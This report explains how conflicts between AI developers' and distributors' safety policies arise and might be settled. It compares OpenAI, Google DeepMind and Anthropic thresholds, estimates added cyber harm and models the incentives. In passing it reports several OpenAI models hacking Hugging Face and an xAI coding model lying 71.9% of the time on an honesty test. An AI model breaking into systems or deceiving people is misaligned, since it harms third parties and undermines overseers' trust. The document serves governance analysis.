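# Settling conflicts between AI safety policies when no one has authority over both parties

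## What it means for safety policies to conflict with no one above them

AI developers, the companies that distribute their models, and teams within both write rules to keep those models from causing harm. These rules often conflict over the same model. A manager can settle a disagreement between two teams in one company, but often nobody has authority over two separate companies, so their disagreement can last until one of them decides to end it.

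Suppose a developer's rules forbid testing a new language model on the public until a safety board has reviewed it. A distributor that builds the model into its search engine has no such rule and wants to try it on a few thousand users next week. The developer objects that the review isn't finished, and the distributor replies that the developer's rules bind only the developer. If the distributor then starts the test, it gets its way without anyone having decided who was right. According to a letter to OpenAI from two members of the US Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024), Microsoft did something similar in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model.

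The parties in this example disagree about whether the developer's rule applies to the distributor. Their policies don't contradict each other in the strict sense, where one requires what the other forbids, because the distributor could wait without breaking any of its own rules.

The distributor can also be the stricter party. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Microsoft wanted to offer it on Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of models for business customers, but ran its own tests first. After reports of "ugly" safety findings, Microsoft restricted the model to a private preview for selected customers, according to Çıtak's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025), which cites The Verge. Microsoft opened general access on 30 September, almost twelve weeks after xAI's release, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Brings xAI's Grok 4 To Azure AI Foundry* (2025). Even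 then, Microsoft warned customers on the catalogue page *Grok 4* (2025) that it had found the model "less aligned" than others it offered this way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests.

Nobody had to rule on that difference because Microsoft, the stricter party, also controlled the platform and could keep Grok 4 off it without asking xAI to change anything. The developer in the search-engine example has already handed over its model, so its stricter rule has much less effect.

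### Policies, frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety policy is any written rule on how people may train, test, release or use an AI model, if the rule is meant to limit harm. Both a two-line instruction to a test team and a long public document count. A safety framework is a developer's published safety policy for its most capable models. It ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

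Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Microsoft and Amazon also distribute other companies' models, so a distributor may have its own framework, though it may also have none. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published texts, lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

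A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as access limits, filters against misuse, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain thresholds, by METR's count, and all twelve include commitments to some safeguards on deployment.

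OpenAI's framework, in the second version that METR quotes, ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, that means meaningfully helping someone with only basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and suitable security during development. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a real risk of a new kind of threat, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. The developer therefore measures the model, compares the result with the threshold, and either applies the safeguards or holds the model back.

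The developer controls every step in that procedure. It chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides what "sufficiently" means. It can also change the text when it likes, even after a partner has planned around the existing threshold. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, so the wording above may already be out of date.

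### Who stands above whom

Co-ordinate parties are teams or organisations of equal standing that cannot give each other orders. An arbiter is a person or body whose decision on a dispute both parties must follow. Whether an arbiter exists depends mostly on how the parties are related. Five relations cover the cases that come up with AI models.

Two teams in one company have a common superior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from there to the public. A Safety Advisory Group sits above the reviewers, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above that group. If the research team and the product team read a rule differently, someone has the authority to tell both what it means. But OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review such determinations, so some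 disputes may never reach it. Outsiders also have trouble seeing who holds the authority. In 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a flowchart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto, which suggests that the public documents hadn't made this clear.

A developer and its commercial partner have, at best, a nominal common superior. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but the GPT-4 test in India reportedly bypassed that board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes a month of close work with xAI on responsible design and a round of safety tests, but mentions no body with authority over both firms.

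Outside evaluators are specialists, in a private organisation or a government institute, who test a model that isn't theirs. No one has authority over both them and the developer, and they work on the developer's terms. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible" if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. Its advisory group may also ask for an independent opinion, which it considers alongside other evidence. Anthropic went further in the version of its policy that METR quotes and promised an outside review roughly once a year, but the review would cover whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not the substance of its decisions. An evaluator can therefore report that a model is too dangerous to release, and the developer can release it anyway. When OpenAI was about to give the US AI Safety Institute early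 access to its next model, Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute would have the authority to delay or halt the release.

The contract settles most conflicts between an AI supplier and its customers. A business that uses Grok 4 through Azure, for example, has to follow Microsoft's code of conduct. Microsoft also tells it to run its own evaluations before putting the model into production, because the model may produce kinds of harm that Microsoft's content filter does not cover. The seller can write the terms and withdraw the service, but it is still one of the two parties. A court has authority over both, but it is of little help in a conflict of safety policies, because a judge can decide whether someone broke the contract, not whether a hospital's rule or a software company's rule is safer. A customer with stricter rules than its supplier can usually do little except switch features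 off or buy elsewhere.

No common authority decides what rival developers put in their safety rules. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, each on its own terms. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later complained of having to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards for the whole industry, which so far remain only OpenAI's proposal. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises the argument that such standards would let a developer be careful without losing ground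 to its rivals.

In principle, a state has authority over every company on its territory. But that authority doesn't help two companies that need an answer before a launch if the state hasn't legislated on the question, and existing laws mostly don't address it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but it doesn't set the thresholds. Two developers can therefore set opposite thresholds for the same danger, follow them faithfully, and both be within the law.

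### Four things an arbiter might do

People who say that a dispute "needs an arbiter" may have any of four powers in mind. In the search-engine example, each power would be used to settle a different question.

| Power | What it would answer |
| --- | --- |
| Make a rule | Must a model pass a safety review before a test on the public? |
| Interpret the rule | Does a trial on a few thousand users count as a test on the public? |
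| Find the facts | Has the board finished its review, and has the trial already begun? |
| Enforce the result | Who can cut off the distributor's access, or make it pay? |

A developer holds the first three over its own framework and, unless a law prevents it, the fourth as well. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects to this concentration. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so her verdicts on particular companies call for some caution. Her cases are still useful because they go wrong at different points.

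Some conflicts are about what a policy means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first with a High rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's safety framework as requiring, at that rating, safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long stretches. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Whoever was right, no independent body could rule on the meaning before the model shipped. More testing would not have helped much, because the dispute was over the framework's wording.

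The Google case depends on which model was running in "Deep Think", a mode of Gemini 3 that Google updated that same month. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, though she may be wrong. Somebody at Google knew which model it was, but no outsider had the power to find out.

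Shared rules would not remove this problem. OpenAI wants to base common thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Two rivals could agree to the same threshold and still be unable to tell whether either had crossed it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

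California has nearly the reverse arrangement. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher, but the developer writes most of what the state enforces. An outside evaluator may be excellent at finding facts but have no power to make a rule or stop a release.

A body can therefore hold one of these powers without the others, and the missing arbiter need not be a single body. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards, auditors check companies against them, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Separating these powers can also help two parties who are already in a dispute. If they agree on the rule and disagree only about a test result, a laboratory they both trust may be enough, and it needs no authority over them beyond their promise to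 accept what it finds. If they want different rules, more measurement will not resolve the dispute.

Anyone handling such a conflict should therefore start by comparing the two policies to find what the parties disagree about. They should then ask why the difference has lasted, and whether someone set a rule aside with the right to do so or simply broke it. Next, they should find a way to operate safely while the question is open. Only then should they choose whether to settle it by agreement, through an industry body or outside experts, through the law, or, if all of those fail, by acting alone.

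## Comparing two policies to find the real conflict

Two safety policies can agree on almost everything and still conflict over one clause. To find that clause, the parties can compare five main points in each policy: its scope, its trigger, the test for whether a model has reached the trigger, the required safeguard, and who signs off.

### Collecting the current texts

A developer may have more than one policy on the same risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly overlaps with it and exists to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the dangers the company ranks as most severe, and Anthropic handles other legal requirements in separate documents. Someone who reads only one document per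 company can therefore conclude that a rule is missing when it is in another document.

The other mistake is to compare old versions of the policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in July 2026. For cyber attacks it quoted version 3.0 of both Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's policy, though both companies had already replaced those versions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The paper's findings on cyber attacks still hold under the newer versions, but part of what it reports on biological weapons is out of date. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy is from April 2025, and OpenAI was revising it in August 2026.

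METR's comparison of twelve frameworks is even older. It dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and lists cyber operations among the threats Anthropic covers. But it is still a good guide to which clauses to look for. Besides capability thresholds and safeguards on deployment, METR found measures to protect model weights in eleven frameworks, evaluation schedules in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven committed the developer to testing in a way that doesn't underestimate what a model can do. All twelve had some provision for accountability and updates.

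Six of the frameworks contained everything METR looked for: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But two frameworks with the same headings can have very different rules under them, so they have to be compared clause by clause.

### Reading the policies clause by clause

The first thing to compare is scope, because a rule that doesn't cover the planned activity can't conflict with anything. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first "external deployment", meaning a release to anyone outside Google. But it may skip the assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A partner planning a trial on a few thousand search users would want to know whether Google DeepMind counts that as small. Scope also depends on what counts as one model. Google DeepMind treats two versions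 as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run, a definition it added two months after the dispute over Deep Think.

The trigger is the event or finding that brings the safeguards into force. It is easy to confuse with the test, which is how the developer finds out whether a model has reached the trigger. Two companies with identical triggers can still reach different conclusions if their tests differ. Anterola and colleagues report that models gained up to 59% in one simulated network attack when they could process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. A company that tests with the lower limit may honestly report that its model is below the trigger, while a partner that tests with the higher limit finds that the model is above it.

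When comparing safeguards, the exceptions matter as much as the main requirement. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each of its main thresholds, on a scale that broadly follows one from the research organisation RAND. But it can decide that a different level is adequate, for instance if the protection matches that of other models with similar abilities. A partner who copies the recommended level into a contract without the exception therefore writes a stricter rule than Google DeepMind's own.

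The clause on who approves decisions is often the vaguest. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", and an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance thin. Anthropic is more specific. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve its risk reports and the plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. If two policies differ only in who must approve a decision, the parties may agree on the substance and only need to know whose approval to wait for.

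### Five ways in which two clauses can differ

Two policies truly contradict each other when no act satisfies both. Anthropic has promised to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Suppose an outside laboratory's security rules let it share a dangerous test result only if at most twenty people at Anthropic will see it. If the result belongs in the report, Anthropic must break one of the two rules, either by showing the result to too many people or by leaving it out.

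Cases where a party cannot obey both rules are probably rarer than people in a dispute believe. Most safety rules forbid something until a condition is met, and a party can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. But neither side usually wants to cancel the project, so it is more useful to ask whether they could obey both rules and still continue the joint work. If they could, they have some other kind of difference.

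Two policies may differ only in strictness, in which case following the stricter one satisfies both. For a model that has substantially sped up AI research, Google DeepMind recommends security level 3. Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, point to roughly level 4 for a similar case. Level 4 builds on level 3, so a company that protects its weights at level 4 meets both standards, though the parties may still argue about the cost.

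Policies can also use the same word for different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both rate biological dangers as "High" or "Critical". In the texts that METR quotes, Microsoft gives a "Critical" rating to a model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known biological weapon, while OpenAI rates that kind of help as only "High". Microsoft distributes OpenAI's models, so staff at the two companies could agree that a model is "High" but mean different levels of danger.

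"Uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, has a similar problem, because it depends on what the attacker had before. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. The same model can therefore show large uplift over the 2021 baseline and modest uplift over the 2023 one. Before arguing about a result, the parties should check that they used the same baseline.

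Sometimes only one of the two policies has a rule on an issue. The party with the rule tends to see its absence from the other policy as a gap, while the second party takes it to mean the activity is permitted. Neither reading is reliable until someone has checked the second party's other documents.

The remaining possibility is that two policies have different triggers. Each policy may apply in cases where the other doesn't, so there may be no stricter policy to follow. The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in this way on cyber attacks. A difference in triggers is easy to mistake for a difference in strictness.

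### Three frameworks on cyber attacks

| Clause | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Cybersecurity is one of three tracked categories | Cyber attacks are one of four risk domains | Four thresholds, none for cyber attacks |
| Trigger | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them. Critical: it can attack well-defended systems in new ways with almost no human help | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
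| Test | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Early-warning evaluations, with an alert level set slightly before the trigger | None |
| Safeguard | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: during development as well | Security level 2+, and measures that bring the remaining risk of an external release down to an acceptable level | None |
| Sign-off | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and with oversight from a board committee | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for the risks that the policy covers |

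Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework kept the cyber trigger of version 3.0 word for word but raised the recommended security to level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also added lower thresholds for some other dangers, but none for cyber attacks.

OpenAI's trigger depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can be High under OpenAI's policy without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies but add little to the harm that criminals already do.

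The reverse can happen too. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold depends on the word "automating", although a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work. Such a model might add enough severe harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold, while OpenAI could argue that it was not yet High. OpenAI could also argue the opposite, because its text says "including by automating", which leaves room for other ways to remove a bottleneck. Adopting "the stricter policy" is not an option here, so a partner bound by both would have to apply safeguards as soon as a model reached either threshold.

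A developer can act on a capability trigger quickly, without first estimating damage. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluating its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen safeguards across all stages of training. Google DeepMind has only one cyber threshold, so it has no counterpart to Critical on which the two companies could agree.

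Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, described dangerous cyber abilities and warned that they could pose serious risks, but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and version 3.4 still has thresholds only for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The finding of Anterola and colleagues still holds on this point.

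Their statement that "Anthropic has no cyber threshold" goes further than the evidence, though, because it rests on this one policy. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, which covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by capability. In June 2026, it also proposed legal duties for developers that would cover offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). A partner who wants to know Anthropic's rule should therefore start with the compliance framework.

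Two releases in April 2026 show the effect of a missing trigger. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, opened an access programme for trusted users and published its test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview was also High by OpenAI's definition, but nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy came into force. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy didn't require them, so an outsider could not have used the policy to predict what Anthropic would do.

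### Translating a capability into expected harm

To compare a rule about abilities with a rule about harm, someone has to convert one into the other. Anterola and colleagues do this with a standard calculation from risk analysis. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm that each success causes:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

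They make the calculation once without the model and once with it, and the difference is the harm that the model adds. They then add up the differences for all types of attack and multiply the total by an exposure factor, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online interface and lower if the developer admits only selected users. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

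As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is 20 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If a new model with public access raises the success rate to 3%, 30 attacks succeed and the harm rises to $150 million, so the model adds $50 million a year. If the developer restricts access enough to cut the exposure to one fifth, the model adds $10 million a year.

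Now suppose one company's rule requires safeguards once a model adds $40 million of harm, while the other company's rule requires them once a model can automate an attack, as this model can.

| | Public access | Restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added harm per year | $50 million | $10 million |
| Harm trigger at $40 million | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Capability trigger | Fires | Fires |

The two companies agree about the public release and disagree about the restricted one, although neither disputes what the model can do. They would agree about both if each successful attack cost $25 million instead of $5 million, because the restricted release would then add $50 million and both triggers would fire. An argument that began over principles might therefore turn out to be about the average cost of an attack, which the companies could investigate together.

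Google DeepMind's real procedure is more complicated than the harm trigger in this example. It defines its thresholds for a model without safeguards, and considers the size of the release later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A Google model could therefore reach the threshold and still go to a small group of users. OpenAI could also release a High model to a small group, if it decided that restricting access was a sufficient safeguard. Because companies with different triggers may make the same decision, they should check whether harmonising the wording would change any release before they spend months on it.

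Using their own figures, Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to it. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage threshold for catastrophic risk in California and New York law. To stay below that threshold, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Only use inside the company is clearly below the threshold. Access for trusted users might also be below it if an audit confirmed that the checks on those users work.

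These results deserve much less confidence than the method. The authors openly say that they chose the success rates, volumes and exposure factors themselves. They start from an outside estimate of $500 billion of cybercrime a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure scales with it. Their total also adds up a year of mostly small incidents, while the legal limit applies to a single incident.

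They also assume that AI gives defenders no help. This matters most for phishing, email fraud and common malware, which make up 73% of the total and against which they judge defensive AI to be most mature. Leaving those attacks out still gives about $18 billion. Even with the lowest estimate of existing cybercrime, public access would add over $13 billion. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion is therefore fairly robust to these two assumptions. It still depends on their guess at how much a model adds to existing crime, which neither check varies.

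### A common floor

A common floor is a minimum requirement that all parties accept while each stays free to be stricter. Anterola and colleagues pair it with a shared way of measuring, so that outsiders can check whether a model has reached the floor. This appeals to two parties in a dispute because neither has to give up its own policy.

Their proposed floor for cyber attacks uses the simulated attack on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differed, a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, and doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. All developers would use the same software set-up and budget of 100 million tokens, with the number of attempts fixed in advance. In the paper's comparison, no model from before April 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos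 Preview would both have reached the floor, whatever their developers' own policies required.

To guard against a lucky run, the authors add the condition that the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success rate must be above zero. This doesn't help, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts would trigger the floor with or without the condition. If the parties want protection against luck, they should ask for a second success or a minimum rate.

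The floor is also quite low. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February 2026, although the model failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack, so OpenAI's own rule applied at least two months before the floor would have. OpenAI would therefore become laxer if it replaced its framework with the floor, but the floor only has to cover developers whose own rules apply later or not at all.

Anterola and colleagues accept that the open question now concerns higher levels of capability. They want further levels for models that discover and exploit unknown flaws in real software, and for models that break into well-defended targets unaided. They cite a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source programs. A floor also needs someone to check the results and act on them, and no organization has that job yet.

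### Why biological weapons get no number

The three companies use similar wording for their lower thresholds on biological weapons. All describe significant help for people with limited training or resources, mostly in making known weapons. Anterola and colleagues still decline to set a floor because they find the evidence too limited.

Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, so researchers can correct a wrong estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so researchers have few records to check an estimate against. Tests of AI models cover only part of the problem. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but an attacker must also obtain materials, turn them into a usable weapon and deliver it. If the attacker is very likely to fail at one of those stages, better planning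 advice adds little to the overall chance of success.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the whole process, in trials that compare how well people plan with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future floor would need, which is expert estimates, with explicit uncertainty, of how much models help at the difficult physical stages.

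The upper threshold shows how quickly such a comparison can go out of date. The paper quotes Anthropic's old wording, under which the test was whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups cause damage far beyond COVID-19. Anthropic had conceded that, taken literally, many existing models already gave significant help with new weapons, and that this wasn't the danger it meant. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May, two months before the paper appeared. The test is now whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anyone comparing OpenAI's policy with the old text would be looking for a conflict that may no longer exist.

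### A different method for automated AI research

AI that does AI research differs from other dangers because it involves no particular attacker or victim. It could speed up progress until defences against every other danger fall behind. Anterola and colleagues see no way to estimate the harm from something without precedent, so they measure the speed of progress instead. They would choose a benchmark with several years of scores, work out the normal trend, and check whether a new model has broken it. Their minimum threshold is progress five times faster than the trend for three months.

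They derive this figure from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to faster progress "for several months", which they read as three. Three months at five times the normal speed yields fifteen months of progress, twelve more than usual. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which also yields twelve extra months over a year. Google DeepMind's requires only that progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, so the figure also fits its text.

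Anthropic settled one ambiguity in July 2026. It would not consider its threshold crossed if AI did much of the research but progress was no faster than before because other sources of progress had run out. The threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing acceleration. The result is the same under the proposed floor, because it also compares progress with the trend.

Although the totals are equal, the timing differs greatly. If AI doubled the speed of progress for a whole year, Anthropic's threshold could apply, provided that automation was a plausible cause. The floor would not apply, because progress never reached five times the trend. The authors deliberately picked the threshold that takes the most advanced abilities to reach, since every company has in effect already accepted that much. Such a floor is easy to agree on but adds little, because it requires nothing new of the company with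 the least demanding rule.

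## Why the differences persist

Even after someone finds the clause on which two policies differ, the difference tends to last if removing it would mean somebody loses money, time or freedom and nobody can make them accept the loss. Some differences last only because nobody has noticed them.

### Caution costs the cautious party

Safeguards take computing power, staff and time. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models in August 2026 had a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for training or serving customers. But if the monitoring stops a model from breaking into another company's systems, much of the benefit goes to that company.

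*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes this as a public-good problem. Everyone gains if the industry can cope with a serious failure, but the company that slows down, releases to fewer users or keeps emergency capacity in reserve bears the cost. Each company therefore invests less than the companies would collectively want. The paper is mainly about preparing for failures, but the same reasoning applies to preventing them. It argues from economic theory and doesn't measure what any company spends.

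Caution also benefits the company that exercises it, which weakens the argument. Microsoft had its own reasons to hold back Grok 4, since business customers could have blamed Microsoft for a harmful model in its catalogue. Companies should therefore be most willing to pay for safeguards against harms that would also hurt them. Two partners will probably agree more easily on protecting customers' data than on reducing the risk of a pandemic, where almost all the victims would be people with no connection to either.

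### Vague rules leave room to bargain

A company that writes down an exact trigger gives up some freedom. Mengesha argues that companies resist exact triggers because vague ones preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. An exact trigger can also be set at the wrong level. If it goes off too easily, people stop trusting it and press for a weaker one, and if it goes off too late, harm builds up unnoticed.

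The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a few words of this kind. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does mention autonomy. OpenAI read a condition about autonomy into the requirement, although it said it had no robust way to test for that ability, according to Gallagher. The critics' reading is better because the requirement itself contains no such condition. But the neighbouring column gives OpenAI some support, and outsiders can hardly show that a model meets a condition its developer cannot measure.

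Parties can disagree about even an exact limit if its scope is unclear. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of a model if it lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

Sometimes a rule is vague because the people who wrote it don't know where the line belongs. A partner can test for this by proposing exact wording, including a number, for the next release only. A developer that is merely unsure will probably argue about the number, while one that wants to keep its freedom will object to having any number.

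### Nobody has the job of comparing policies

Each developer's safety staff check its models against its own policy. Mengesha finds that these policies name internal triggers and decision-makers, but that companies have no agreed way to raise problems with each other. The people in charge might not discuss their rules with each other until a crisis.

Before OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the company's safeguards are sufficient, it reviews other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. It does this to estimate how much risk already exists. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the group to tell a partner when the two companies' rules conflict, so staff may discover a conflict only when a launch is close. Rivals may also avoid comparing draft policies because they fear breaking competition law.

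Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file the actions they would take in given scenarios. Reviewers would then compare the filings for gaps and overlaps, which is currently no one's job. Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out.

### Teams inside one company

Two teams in one company have a superior who could settle their disagreement quickly, but someone has to report it first, and often neither team wants to. A product team may be responsible for meeting a launch date and a security team for preventing break-ins, with each reporting to a different executive. A two-week delay appears on the product team's schedule immediately, but there is no record of the break-in it prevented.

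The rules can also change as a model moves through the company. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse at public release. A researcher and a product manager can therefore treat the same model differently while both following company rules.

OpenAI has also divided responsibility for judging severe risks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which cites the Financial Times, the company broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks after several OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tools. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cyber attacks. OpenAI described the cuts as "streamlining" before its stock-market listing, and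 Altman had asked employees to drop side projects and focus on ChatGPT.

This arrangement makes it easier for two teams to read one policy differently without noticing. Engadget doesn't report that any did, and the Safety Advisory Group might still catch such a difference. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". This prevents deadlock, but it also lets a team in a hurry go straight to leadership. The board's safety committee can review leadership's decision afterwards, but only the full board can reverse it.

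### A game between two developers

Two developers who would both prefer strict safeguards may still choose lax ones if each doubts that the other will be strict. Suppose developers A and B each choose strict or lax safeguards without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each developer, counting both profit and safety, with A's result first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
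| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is lax | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both are strict, neither wants to switch, because its result would fall from 4 to 3. If both are lax, neither wants to switch alone either, because its result would fall from 2 to 0. The developers can therefore get stuck in the worse outcome. A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that B is strict:

average result if A is strict = 4*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*

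average result if A is lax = 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, and strictness does better only above that. If A believes B is 60% likely to be strict, strictness gives A 2.4 on average and laxity gives it 2.6, so A should be lax even though it thinks B will probably be strict.

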